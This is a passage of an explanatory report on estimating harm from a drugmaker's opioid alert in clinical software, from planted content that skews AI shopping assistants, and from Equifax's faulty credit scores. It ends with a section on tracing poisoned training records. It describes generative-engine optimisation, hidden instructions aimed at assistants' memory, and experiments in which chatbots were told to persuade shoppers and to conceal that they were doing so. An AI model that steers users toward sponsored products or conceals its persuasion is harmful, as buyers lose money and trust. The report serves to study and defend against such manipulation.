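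The higher rate is weak evidence by itself. The later messages appeared only for patients with repeated or chronic pain, so providers who received them probably treated more such patients and would have prescribed more opioids anyway. Prosecutors do not explain how they allowed for this.

Comparing the same doctors before and after the alert can also mislead. The two companies reported in a poster at a public symposium that the share of care plans with opioid therapy had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. But providers who received the alert recorded about 4,800 to 6,300 more care plans a month than the others. If the total number of plans grew by more than 64%, the number with opioid therapy rose even though the share fell. Opioid prescribing was also declining across the country, so a fall among Practice Fusion's users would not show that the alert was harmless.

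### Difference-in-differences, step by step

Li and Zhou studied 57,138 doctors who treated patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Of these, 5,401 had adopted Practice Fusion before the alert existed. The others used different software but worked in the same areas and specialties. For each doctor, Li and Zhou counted the yearly insurance claims for long-acting opioids, the category that includes extended-release drugs. The calculation subtracts one change from another:

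effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

The table applies it to the average yearly claims per doctor.

| Doctors | 2013–2015 | 2016–2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed (Practice Fusion) | 16.20 | 13.72 | −2.49 |
| Unexposed (other software) | 17.49 | 13.86 | −3.63 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +1.14 |

The alert led to an estimated 1.14 extra claims per doctor per year. Among doctors who did not see it, annual claims fell by 3.63 per doctor. If the exposed doctors' claims had fallen by the same amount, they would have made 12.57 claims a year, which is the estimated clean outcome, but they made 13.72. A before-and-after comparison of the exposed doctors would misleadingly suggest that the alert prevented about 2.5 claims a year, because prescribing was falling everywhere. Comparing the two groups in 2016–2018 alone would misleadingly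 suggest that it prevented 0.14, because the exposed doctors had started from a lower level.

Li and Zhou's own estimate is lower, at 5.9% or about 0.8 claims. They compared doctors within the same area and year and adjusted for differences in their patients, such as age and health. They also worked mainly with percentage changes, which matters when two groups start at different levels. If the exposed doctors' claims had fallen by the same percentage as the others' (20.8%), the clean outcome would be 12.84 and the effect 0.88. The data cannot show whether, without the alert, the exposed doctors' claims would have fallen by the same percentage as the others' or by the same number.

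Percentage estimates can also be distorted when many doctors have no claims. Li and Zhou's main method found an 11.4% rise in the days of opioid supply, but a method better suited to counts with many zeros gave 5.2%. They acknowledge that the first figure is inflated. Their estimate of about $2 million a year in extra Medicare costs for these doctors relies on the main method, so it may be about double what it should be.

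### Prescribing after the alert ended

The harm apparently kept growing after the alert was removed, whereas the lung-cancer example assumed that it stops growing once the hospital withdraws the model. In 2019–2021, with the alert gone for most of the period, the exposed doctors made 11.6% more claims than expected, about double the earlier effect.

After limiting the influence of extreme values, Li and Zhou found 0.74 extra claims per doctor per year in 2016–2018 and 1.43 in 2019–2021. Across 5,401 doctors, that is about 12,000 extra claims in the first period and 23,000 in the second. A count that stopped at the end of 2018 would miss about two-thirds of them.

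These claims come from one insurance programme and a small share of the software's users. If all 97,000 providers had reacted the same way, they would have added roughly 200,000 Medicare claims while the alert ran. So either the prosecutors' figure of "tens of thousands" is cautious, or most of the other providers prescribed few opioids.

Li and Zhou argue that doctors formed a habit, but patients may instead have become dependent and kept asking for the drug. To separate the two explanations, Li and Zhou looked at doctors who moved to a new city after 2019 and so saw mostly new patients. The effect among them was 13.9%, but so few doctors moved that chance could explain it. Among doctors who changed their main workplace, the effect was 15.3% and clearly not due to chance, but these doctors may have kept some of their patients.

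Doctors who saw the alert prescribed opioids to 4.3% more patients, with no significant change in the supply per patient. The margin of error for supply per patient is about 8 percentage points either way, so existing patients could still account for part of the rise in prescribing.

The cost of repairing the harm depends on whether the effect lasted because of doctors' habits or patients' dependence. Doctors can change a bad habit once they learn of the manipulation, but dependent patients need treatment. The lasting effect was smaller in states where people searched more for "Practice Fusion" on Google after the settlement, which is some evidence for habit.

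### Do the assumptions hold?

Difference-in-differences assumes that, without the alert, prescribing in the two groups would have followed parallel trends. Nobody can check this for the years after 2016, so Li and Zhou checked the years before. They found no significant divergence between 2013 and 2015, but three years are too few to reveal a slow drift. They also calculated that the result would stay significant at the usual 95% level if the groups drifted apart after 2016 for reasons other than the alert, as long as the drift from one year to the next was at most three-quarters of the largest year-to-year drift before the alert. If the later drift was as large as the earlier one, the result would be significant only at the 90% level. The evidence for an effect is therefore good but not overwhelming.

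Purdue's sales visits are one possible source of such drift. In 2013–2015, 5.9% of the exposed doctors and 6.7% of the others received meals, gifts or other benefits from Purdue in a given year. In 2016–2018 the shares were 4.7% and 4.2%. Purdue's marketing thus declined less among the exposed doctors, which could have kept their prescribing up even without the alert. Li and Zhou adjusted for these payments, and the effect remained significant. They also checked prescriptions for drugs that the alert did not promote, such as antibiotics and antipsychotics. Those prescriptions should have risen too if the exposed practices had become busier, but they did not.

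Li and Zhou identified Practice Fusion users through a federal programme that paid doctors up to $44,000 each to adopt certified record systems and published which product each doctor used. The exposed doctors chose Practice Fusion between 2011 and 2015, so they cannot have chosen it because of a secret alert that began in 2016. But the records don't show which doctors saw the alert. If some exposed doctors rarely saw it, the average understates its effect on those who saw it often.

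Doctors who switched systems could also distort the comparison. In a given year, only 0.08% of doctors switched to Practice Fusion and 0.3% to any other system, and their earlier opioid prescribing did not predict whether they would switch. The programme's records do not cover switches after it ended in 2016, so a doctor who left Practice Fusion in 2017 still counts as exposed, which again makes the estimated effect too small. The same happens when a patient starts an opioid with an exposed doctor and continues it with an unexposed one, because the later claims count in the wrong group. Errors in classifying exposure therefore mostly make the estimate too low, whereas a failure of parallel trends could make it too high or too low.

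Li and Zhou also report that the effect was largest, at 18.1%, among doctors with no long-acting claims in 2015, and disappeared among those with about three. They attribute this to experienced prescribers relying on their own judgement. However, doctors with unusually many claims in one year tend to have fewer in the next, whatever software they use. This tendency could explain some of the pattern, because the reported regression includes no separate term for it.

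### From an extra prescription to dependence, overdose and death

The next step is to multiply the extra exposure by its risk, as in the lung-cancer example. Li and Zhou found about 21 extra days of opioid supply per doctor per year in 2016–2018 and 43 in 2019–2021. For 5,401 doctors over six years, that adds up to about 2,850 patient-years (one patient-year is one person taking the drug for a year).

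The risk per patient-year is harder to establish. **The rates in this paragraph are invented** to show how much the estimated number of deaths depends on them. If the drug causes one additional overdose death per 1,000 patient-years, the extra prescriptions led to about 3 deaths. If it causes ten, they led to about 29. Dependence would be more common than death, and its harm would depend on how long it lasts and whether the patient gets treatment. These estimates cover only the Medicare patients of the doctors in the study.

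A measured rate would have to come from patients like these, whose average age was over 70, because older people with other illnesses may react differently to opioids. It would also have to compare the extended-release opioid with the treatment the patient would otherwise have received. The harm is the whole risk of the opioid for a patient who would have received physical therapy, but only the difference in risk between the two drugs for one who would have taken an immediate-release opioid. In December 2016, Practice Fusion told Purdue that doctors were generally shifting from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. The label of Purdue's leading product warns of greater risks of overdose and death with extended-release forms, but doesn't give the number of extra deaths per prescription.

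Li and Zhou's data cannot show which of these was more common. Short-acting claims are more than 20 times as numerous as long-acting ones, so even if every extra long-acting prescription had replaced a short-acting one, short-acting claims would have fallen by only about a quarter of 1%. That is far too little to detect, because Li and Zhou's estimate of 2.5% fewer short-acting claims among exposed doctors has a margin of error of more than 3 percentage points.

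Li and Zhou compared areas to look for the harm itself. They found that in 2020 and 2021, areas with 1% more Practice Fusion adopters had 0.48% more Medicare patients in treatment programmes for opioid addiction. Medicare began covering these programmes only in 2020, so there are no earlier figures to compare with, and Li and Zhou present the result as a correlation. Areas with many adopters may have had more addiction before the alert, or more clinics.

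Another of their results suggests that comparisons between areas capture much more than the alert's effect. Among privately insured people, having 1% more adopters was associated with 0.53% more spending on Purdue's products in the later period. Exposed doctors were about a tenth of the doctors in the study. If a tenth of doctors prescribe 11.6% more, the total rises by about 1%, so having 1% more exposed doctors should raise it by only about 0.01%. The measured association is about 50 times as large. The patients and products differ from those in the Medicare comparison, but those differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

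Harm is also hard to attribute to the alert because the opioid epidemic had many other causes. Purdue had marketed its opioid OxyContin aggressively since 1996, and many patients had taken opioids for years before the alert. Heroin and illegally made fentanyl killed many people who had no recent prescription. Someone who died of an overdose in 2020 may have received opioids from several doctors and bought others on the street. A few dozen additional deaths would not be noticeable in national statistics. Li and Zhou studied treatment programmes instead of overdose deaths partly because deaths are too rare to compare reliably.

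The problem is worse for a single patient. If exposed doctors made 5.9% more claims in 2016–2018 than they would have without the alert, only about one in 18 of their claims was due to it. In the later period, the share was about one in ten. By comparison, the chance that a skipped inspection had caused a given failure in the uninspected boilers was two in three. A patient might be able to prove that a prescription led to addiction, but the doctor would probably have written it without the alert. The alert may be more likely to have caused prescriptions written directly after it appeared. The prosecutors' rounded figures for these, "tens of thousands" out of "hundreds of thousands", are consistent with a share anywhere from about 1% to nearly half.

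### What the $145 million measures

In January 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020) divides it into three parts.

| Part | Amount | What it relates to |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $25,398,300 | Soliciting and taking illegal payments from the opioid maker |
| Forfeiture | $959,700 | The sum that the opioid maker paid |
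| Civil settlement | $118,642,000 | Alleged false claims on public funds |

None of the three depends on how many patients became dependent or died. The forfeiture equals what Practice Fusion received, so it would have been the same if every doctor had ignored the alert. The fine punishes the company for taking part in a kickback scheme, which is a crime whether or not anyone is harmed. In setting the terms of the agreement, prosecutors also considered that Practice Fusion had cooperated only after learning that they were ready to bring charges, which is unrelated to how much patients were harmed.

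The civil part comes closest to compensation, but it compensates the government rather than patients. In the settlement, the U.S. Department of Justice treats requests for payment as false if they concern prescriptions "tainted" by kickbacks. A prescription that relieved severe pain can therefore count as a false claim, just like one that led to a fatal overdose. The loss counted is the public money spent on the drug, which may be a small fraction of the harm to a patient who becomes addicted.

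According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the $118.6 million civil settlement also resolves allegations about 13 other drug-company alerts. It covers a further allegation that Practice Fusion obtained certification for its software by misrepresenting what the software could do, which led doctors to claim federal incentive payments they were not entitled to. The announcement does not specify how much of the settlement relates to the opioid alert. Apart from what Practice Fusion admitted in the criminal case, these are allegations that no court has ruled on.

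Dividing $145 million by 230 million alerts gives 63 cents per alert, and dividing it by 50,000 additional prescriptions would give $2,900 per prescription. An insurer who used either figure to price a similar risk would be pricing the legal penalties for kickbacks and false claims, not the harm to patients, which could be much larger or much smaller. The money went to the federal government and participating states, so a patient who became dependent would have to seek compensation separately.

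## Manipulated shopping advice from AI assistants: many small losses

Purdue needed Practice Fusion's agreement to show doctors its alert, but a company can try to make an AI assistant favor its products without the developer's involvement, by planting false content where the assistant will find it. The loss to each buyer is usually small, such as a few euros wasted on worse headphones, but one assistant may advise millions of people. Reporters and security researchers have documented many such attempts but have not measured what buyers lost. Experiments on shoppers give some idea of how large those losses are.

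### The trade in planted recommendations

On 15 March 2026, China's state broadcaster used its annual consumer-rights show to expose the trade in manipulated chatbot recommendations. China Media Project (2026) describes how an industry insider, at the broadcaster's request, invented a wristband called the Apollo-9 with features such as "quantum entanglement sensing". Within hours a popular chatbot was recommending it, and three days later several chatbots were. Providers openly sell this service as "generative engine optimisation", or GEO, for 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765) per three months. The demonstration proved that planted content can change a recommendation, but it could not show a loss because nobody could buy the wristband.

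One provider claimed more than 200 clients in a year and a top-three place on virtually any AI platform, according to CGTN (2026), the broadcaster's international arm. Some providers also offered to spread false information about a client's rivals. Such claims about scale are unreliable. *虚假宣传GEO服务，自己制作牌匾送自己，百付科技被市监部门罚款5万元* (Yang, 2026) reports on a Beijing provider that advertised a 49% market share and a 99% renewal rate. Inspectors found no basis for either number. The company had served only 27 businesses and had no evidence of the results it claimed for them.

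The Beijing regulator fined the company 50,000 yuan. In October, Shenzhen's regulator fined another provider the same amount for inventing industry ratings, according to ITHome's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026). Neither fine is an estimate of harm. *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, by the competition-law scholars Chen and Zhu (2026), explains that regulators can punish false promotion without proving that an AI system cited it or that anyone was deceived. This makes enforcement easier, but it also means that investigators don't need to collect evidence about purchases.

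Microsoft published a report in February 2026 on companies that target assistants' memory. It reviewed 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different hidden instructions from 31 companies, in industries including health and finance. All 31 were real businesses, not criminal groups. Microsoft counted attempts, and their success varied between assistants and over time. The report's example of a finance director who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical.

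### Why buyers do not notice

Planted content changes the assistant's recommendation, which changes what the buyer purchases and causes a loss. To notice the loss, the buyer would have to know what the assistant would have recommended without the planted content. Someone who pays €50 for headphones worth €55 to them has no reason to complain, even if the same €50 would have bought a pair worth €70.

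The advice may not contain a false statement. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a study with simulated shoppers, examines an assistant that asks mainly about features on which a sponsored product does well. The user answers truthfully and the recommendation fits the answers, but another product may suit the user better.

Buyers complain when a product is bad enough. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) found that one-star reviews became more common after Amazon sellers stopped buying fake positive reviews. But those buyers were rating the product, so a count of complaints about manipulation would miss them. It would also miss buyers who received something mediocre and those who thought a €15 loss was not worth an afternoon of their time. General suspicion does little to protect shoppers. *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort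 Markets* (UCLA Anderson Review) describes research in which shoppers were poor at identifying which products had fake reviews, and reading the reviews did not improve their accuracy.

Sales records have a similar gap. Iannelli and Ai (2026) found in *From Prompt to Purchase* that most people don't look up a brand after an assistant recommends it, and that those who do mostly start with a Google search. If they then buy, the shop's records list Google as the source of the sale and don't show the assistant's role.

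### How a randomised test would measure the loss

Li and Zhou had to compare doctors who had chosen their own software. An assistant's operator can instead assign users at random, so the two groups differ only by chance. If it suspects that certain sources are false, it can remove them from the answers of half its users and compare what the two halves buy, without planting any false sources itself. The other half stays exposed to the suspect sources during the test, which is easier to justify for headphones than for medicines.

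The operator should randomise users instead of single questions, because planted content in an assistant's memory can affect later answers. It should also compare everyone in each group, including people who ignored the advice. Those who follow recommendations may differ from those who don't, and comparing only them would bring back the problem that randomisation solves. The loss per user is then:

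loss = (value of purchases − price paid) without planted content − (value of purchases − price paid) with it

"Value" here means what a fully informed buyer would pay for the product.

Detecting a small effect requires large test groups. If planted content raises the share of users who buy a product from 2% to 2.2%, the operator needs about 80,000 users per group for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 95% confidence level. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes only about 300 users per group, so a university can run that test, but only a company with many users can run the larger one.

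Outsiders can still test whether planted content changes the recommendation. Because answers vary between runs, Chen and Zhu suggest asking questions in many rounds over different periods and combining the results with records of what the provider published and when.

### How far recommendations shift choices

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book. They randomly designated one book in five as "sponsored", so people choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time.

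| What participants used | Participants | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books listed first | 402 | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 403 | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 404 | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 400 | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 403 | 40.7% | 9.5% |

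The detection score is the share of each participant's guesses about promoted books that were correct, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. The labels and warning did not reduce persuasion by a statistically significant amount.

The fairest measure of persuasion is the 34-percentage-point difference between the second and third rows, because the interface is the same in both. But Salvi and colleagues instructed the chatbots directly, and planted content may work less well. If it only moves a product to the top of the list, the small difference between the first two rows is a better guide to its effect. If it also leads the assistant to praise the product and criticise the alternatives, the effect could be much larger. Criticism seems to matter most, because participants were especially likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had expressed reservations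 about the others.

The experiment provides little evidence about losses. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and more than 60% in every group did. Salvi and colleagues interpret the similar rates as a sign that the chatbots had created real conviction. But participants were choosing between their book and a dollar, so the rates do not show whether they would have preferred the book they would have chosen without persuasion. Sponsorship was also random, so the sponsored books were no worse on average, whereas a company that pays for false praise may well have a worse product.

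Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 each to buy clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. People advised by a version of ChatGPT that steered them towards expensive items spent over €1 more on average than people who used ordinary search, and their purchases had no better ratings. Steering caused only part of the increase, since people using ordinary chatbots also spent more than the search group. The ratings are an imperfect measure of quality because sellers can buy fake ones.

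Effects look much smaller outside the laboratory. Iannelli and Ai, who work for the data company Scrunch AI, matched volunteers' chatbot conversations with their web browsing. Among people with no recent sign of interest in a brand, 7.2% searched for it in the week after an assistant recommended it, compared with 2.9% in earlier weeks. The share who visited a retailer's page for it rose from 0.8% to 1.8%. Similar brands that the answer did not mention gained far less, but some users may already have been leaning towards the recommended brand when they asked.

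Iannelli and Ai did not observe purchases. If one in ten of the extra visitors bought something (an invented rate), 1,000 recommendations would produce one extra sale. Applying the 34-point effect from the book experiment would give 340 extra sales. That effect was larger partly because every participant had to choose a free book on the spot, while many people who ask an assistant about a product are not about to buy one.

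*AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* comes closest to tracing the effect of planted content, passed through an AI system, on real sales. After Amazon introduced AI summaries of customer reviews, products more likely to have fake reviews rose by around 20% in the sales rankings relative to other products. Products sold by Amazon itself, which are harder to manipulate, fell by around 10%. Sales rankings do not measure how many buyers switched or what they lost.

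### What a worse product costs the buyer

*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) shows how to put a monetary value on changed choices, using an experiment that did not involve AI. In the experiment, 10,000 people in the United Kingdom chose among five equally priced headphones, dashboard cameras or vacuum cleaners, one of which the consumer organisation Which? had rated "Don't Buy". Inflated star ratings made participants 5.8 percentage points more likely to choose that product, and fake written reviews added about 6 points.

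Akesson and colleagues then gave accurate information to 1,000 other people and asked what they would pay for each product, using a procedure that rewards honest answers. If these people would pay $30 for the product a shopper would have chosen without the manipulation and $10 for the one the shopper did choose, the shopper's loss is $20. The average loss from inflated ratings and fake text together was 12 cents per dollar spent. Most shoppers would have chosen the same product without the manipulation and lost nothing, so those who switched lost far more than the average.

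### The manipulator's gain, the rival's loss and the buyer's loss

Suppose planted content persuades 10,000 people to buy headphones A instead of headphones B. Both cost €50 to buy and €30 to make. An informed buyer would value A at €55 and B at €70. The maker of A pays €20,000 for the manipulation, and the provider spends all of it on labour and computing. **These figures are invented.**

The maker of A earns €20 on each extra sale, or €200,000 in total, and keeps €180,000 after paying the provider. The maker of B loses €200,000 in profit. The buyers lose €15 each, or €150,000 in total. The table also shows what happens if A sells for €5 more, or costs €10 less to make.

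| Change in € thousand | Same price and cost | A sells for €5 more | A costs €10 less to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of A | +180 | +230 | +280 |
| Maker of B | −200 | −200 | −200 |
| Buyers | −150 | −200 | −150 |
| Society as a whole | −170 | −170 | −70 |

A transfer moves money from one party to another and leaves the total unchanged. In the first column, the €200,000 in profit is a transfer from B's maker to A's. The net loss to society is €170,000: €150,000 because buyers have worse headphones, and €20,000 because people used time and equipment for deception. The higher price in the second column is a transfer from the buyers to A's maker. In the third column, the worse product uses fewer resources, which offsets part of the buyers' loss.

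Which sum is relevant depends on the purpose. B's maker would claim €200,000 in a lawsuit, while a regulator seeking to confiscate the profit from the manipulation would look at A's €180,000. Adding those two sums to the buyers' €150,000 would give €530,000, more than three times the net loss. The example leaves out later effects. If B's maker goes out of business, future buyers lose the better product, and that loss is not a transfer.

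In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024) estimated how fake reviews on Amazon affected manipulators, honest sellers and buyers. They studied about 1,500 products whose sellers had bought fake reviews, along with close competitors, and simulated the same market without the fake reviews. With fake reviews, the manipulators' profits were about $3.7 million higher, honest sellers' profits were $4.3 million lower, and buyers were $1.1 million worse off. The net loss to buyers and all sellers combined was about $1.6 million, less than half of what the manipulators gained.

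Price changes explain part of the difference between the honest sellers' loss and the buyers' loss. Honest sellers cut prices to compete, which transferred some of their profit to buyers, while manipulators raised prices. A randomised test would not capture these changes, because both groups of users pay the same prices. Including them requires a model of the market, and the estimate then depends on the model's assumptions about how buyers and sellers react.

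Buyers in this simulation lose about 0.6 cents per dollar of sales, a twentieth of the 12 cents that Akesson and colleagues found. In their experiment, every exposed participant saw a bad product with fake reviews, and everyone had to choose one of the five products. In the simulation, manipulators made only about one in six sales, shoppers could decide to buy nothing, and many already distrusted ratings. The 12-cent figure therefore fits people who have just seen manipulated advice, while the 0.6-cent figure fits a market in which most purchases are of honest products. Applying the 12 cents to everything people buy after consulting an AI assistant would mean assuming that planted content had reached every one of those purchases.

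## Wrong credit scores: recomputing the decisions and waiting for defaults

A shop's records do not show what a customer would have bought without fake reviews. But Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, still had the underlying data after it sent lenders wrong credit scores for about three weeks in 2022, so it could recompute the scores and list the people affected. Estimating the losses from that list is harder, because most wrong scores changed no decision, and the defaults that follow too high a score can take years to appear.

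### Three weeks of wrong scores

Equifax sells lenders credit scores, which rank people by how likely they are to repay a loan, based on their records of debts and payments. On 17 March 2022, it changed the code on one of its scoring servers and accidentally put test code into live use. The server then calculated some inputs to the scores from a fixed date instead of the current one, according to the *Consent Order* (2025) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator. National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Credit Scores Glitch Still Being Analyzed* (2022) gives two examples: the number of credit inquiries within one month and the age of the oldest account. If the fixed date was in the past, the server would miss recent inquiries, which would raise a score, and understate the age of accounts, which would lower it.

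The wrong credit scores resulted from an error rather than an attack. The scoring formulas were sound but received wrong inputs, as a sound AI model would if someone tampered with the documents it retrieves.

Fannie Mae (2022), a government-backed company that buys mortgages from lenders, said the fault may have affected about 12% of the scores issued in the period. A later settlement covers about 4 million people, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). For most of them the change was small. The CFPB reports that more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were too low by at least 25 points. Equifax (2022) said that fewer than 300,000 people's scores shifted by 25 points or more, but did not separate rises from falls. If both counts are right and cover the same people, up to about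 160,000 had scores at least 25 points too high.

Even the length of the fault is uncertain. Equifax said in 2022 that it had fixed the problem on 6 April, but the CFPB gives 8 April. If applications arrived evenly, two more days would add about 10% to the number of wrong scores.

The errors also varied between lenders. In a letter on the U.S. Senate (2022) website, three members of Congress cited a press report that one big bank had received wrong scores for 18% of its applicants, with an average swing of 8 points. A large car lender had several thousand applicants whose scores had changed by 25 points or more. The members asked Equifax how many wrong scores had led to a refusal or a higher interest rate. On a page for consumers, Equifax said that only "a small number" of the people with changed scores may have received a different credit decision. The CFPB found that thousands may have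 been offered worse terms, but neither this nor Equifax's statement is a count of changed decisions.

### Replaying the decisions

Replay means running the clean system on the inputs stored at the time and listing the decisions that change. The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) describes how Equifax did this for the scores, comparing the scores and inputs affected by the fault with simulated ones from after the correction. Each lender then has to run the corrected scores through its own rules to find the loan decisions that would have changed.

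The table shows how this works for an invented lender that refuses applicants who score below 660, charges 9% interest to those who score 660 to 699, and 8% to those who score 700 or above.

| Applicant | Score sent | Correct score | Decision made | Replayed decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 652 | 668 | Refused | Approved at 9% |
| B | 690 | 705 | Approved at 9% | Approved at 8% |
| C | 671 | 648 | Approved at 9% | Refused |
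| D | 725 | 750 | Approved at 8% | Approved at 8% |

D had the largest shift but lost nothing. B had the smallest shift and pays about $290 too much on a five-year loan of $10,000. The number of changed decisions depends on how many applicants were close to a threshold, so the number of people with large shifts is a poor guide to it.

American mortgage lenders usually use the middle of three bureaus' scores, which adds another step. Suppose the other two bureaus score an applicant at 700 and 710, and Equifax's score falls from 720 to 695. The 25-point error lowers the middle score by only 10 points, from 710 to 700. If Equifax's correct score was already the lowest of the three, a further fall doesn't change the middle score.

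A lender can check a replay by also running the faulty version on the stored inputs. If this does not reproduce the scores that Equifax sent, some inputs are missing or have changed since. The CFPB notes that Equifax also sold wrong inputs to customers whose scores came from other companies' models. Equifax could not recompute those scores without the other companies' models.

Under Fannie Mae's *Equifax Coding Issue* (2022), a letter of instructions to lenders, the corrected score determined the price adjustment on each affected mortgage, but lenders did not have to reconsider the approval. A mortgage approved on an inflated score stayed eligible even if the corrected score was below the minimum. Fannie Mae also promised not to make lenders buy back loans because of this fault alone, which left it with much of the risk that those borrowers would default. Its data exclude refused applicants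 because it buys only loans that lenders have made.

Replay also cannot give a refused applicant the loan they would have had in March. Equifax reportedly began warning lenders only in May. The members of Congress wrote that some lenders were reportedly inviting refused applicants to reapply, but that interest rates had risen since. For someone who reapplied and was approved in summer, the loss is the extra interest over the life of the loan, plus the cost of waiting.

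### What the penalty and the settlement measure

The CFPB ordered Equifax to pay a $15 million penalty in January 2025. According to the CFPB's *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025), the order also covers the company's failures in handling disputes about credit records, so the penalty is not an estimate of the cost of the wrong scores. Equifax accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

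Borrowers had already sued in August 2022. Justia, a legal information site, reports that the first plaintiff, Nydia Jenkins of Florida, said her score was wrong by 130 points. She alleged that a lender refused her a car loan after pre-approving her for it, and that the loan she took instead cost about $2,350 more per year.

In September 2023 the judge dismissed the borrowers' negligence claim because they had not shown that Equifax owed them a duty of care. She let them continue under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy. Maatman, Riley and McCormack report in *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax’s Motion To Dismiss* that Equifax wanted each person's claim analysed separately. The judge thought electronic records might establish cause and effect for the whole group, and replaying the decisions through lenders' rules would provide that evidence.

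The parties settled before a trial could test this. Equifax agreed to pay $100 million but denied wrongdoing, according to AJC's *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026). The judge gave preliminary approval on 17 August 2026, and the law firm Gibbs Mura's *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action* (2026) lists the final hearing for 22 January 2027. People can claim until 28 December 2026, and the expected payment is $95 to $280 each, according to Levine's *Equifax $100M Credit Score Error Settlement* (2026).

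Everyone who makes a valid claim receives the same amount, whatever they lost. Gibbs Mura says the 4 million people had lowered scores, but the agreement covers anyone for whom Equifax sent an incorrect score or input. Applicant C, who received a loan because of an inflated score, would qualify just like applicant A, although the claim form requires claimants to sign a statement that they believe they were harmed. If Jenkins's account is right, even $280 would cover only about six weeks of her extra costs.

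The $100 million total does not measure the harm either. It is a compromise between the damages a court could have awarded and the chance that the borrowers would win nothing. For wilful violations, the Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person without proof of loss, or $400 million to $4 billion for 4 million people. Equifax argued that such a verdict would be unconstitutional.

### Comparing applicants on either side of a cut-off

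Replay identifies the wrongly refused applicants but does not measure how much the refusal harmed them. Comparing all refused applicants with all approved ones would exaggerate the harm, because the refused applicants were already in worse financial shape. Regression discontinuity compares only people just below a lender's cut-off with people just above it. If the cut-off is 660, for example, an applicant who scores 658 is much like one who scores 661, but the lender refuses the first and approves the second. A sudden jump in later outcomes at the cut-off is therefore probably due to the decision.

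Lenders usually make exceptions to their cut-offs, so the jump has to be divided by the change in the refusal rate:

cost of a refusal = (average cost just below − average cost just above) ÷ (refusal rate just below − refusal rate just above)

**The following figures are invented.** Over the next two years, people with scores just below 660 pay an average of $900 in interest and fees on all their borrowing, and people just above pay $600. The lender refuses 80% of those just below and 20% of those just above. Dividing the $300 difference in payments by the 0.6 difference in refusal rates gives a cost of $500 per refusal. With 1,000 people on each side and a standard deviation of $2,000 in what they pay, the 95% range is about $210 to $790. Including people further from the cut-off would narrow the range but make the two groups less alike.

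The method fails if applicants can push themselves just over the cut-off, for example by learning where it is and paying off a card the day before they apply. An unusually large number of applicants just above 660, or a jump in age or income at that score, would be a warning sign. The result can also be misleading if other lenders use the same cut-off, because someone at 658 may then face several refusals and the $500 would be the cost of all of them together. Interest payments are also an incomplete measure of harm, since a person who goes without a car pays no interest on it but may lose a job.

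The estimate applies only to people near the cut-off. That covers most of the Equifax errors, because about three-quarters of the people whose scores were at least 10 points too low were off by less than 25 points. Anyone refused because of such an error had a correct score less than 25 points above the cut-off. Jenkins's alleged error was 130 points, and a borrower whose correct score is that far above the cut-off might lose much more from a refusal.

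### Finding the bad records in a learning model

Equifax knew which code was wrong and had a correct version. A lender whose model learned from poisoned records first has to find those records. If it has a trusted backup of the training data, it can compare the current data with the backup. Otherwise it can start from decisions that look wrong and search for the training records that led to them.

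Influence estimates are one way to do this. They approximate how one decision would change if the lender deleted one training record and retrained the model, without actually retraining it. For a model trained on n records:

change in applicant x's score ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The last term, ∇ℓ(z), describes how record z pulls the model's settings during training. H measures how strongly the rest of the data holds those settings in place, and ∇f(x) describes how the applicant's score changes when they move. A record has a large influence if it pulls the settings hard in a direction that changes this applicant's score and that few other records hold in place. The lender ranks all records by influence and inspects those at the top.

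Adding up the influences of individual records works for small groups of records but can be far off for large ones. Suppose a model predicts the default rate for a group of borrowers as the share of 1,000 past loans that defaulted, and that 100 did. An attacker relabels 50 of those defaults as repaid, and the prediction falls from 10% to 5%. The formula estimates that deleting one "repaid" record raises the prediction by 0.005 percentage points, so deleting the 50 false ones should raise it to 5.25%, close to the exact answer of 5.26%. But if the lender deleted 500 "repaid" records, the formula would give 7.5%, while the exact answer is 10%.

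The example also shows that deleting poisoned records may not restore the clean model. After the 50 false records are deleted, the prediction is still only about half the correct 10%, because the 50 defaults are missing from the data. To restore the clean model, the lender has to find out the original labels.

The approximation is less reliable in large neural networks. It assumes that training has settled at a single best set of values, but a network has many nearly equivalent sets, and training usually stops before reaching any of them. H is also too large to calculate exactly, so tracing tools simplify it or replace it with records of how the model changed during training. Accurate records can also be influential. If an applicant has an unusual work history, for example, the model may rely on a handful of accurate records from similar people. The ranking is therefore best used to choose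 which records to investigate. To test a suspicion, the lender can correct the suspect records, retrain the model, and see whether the odd decisions disappear.

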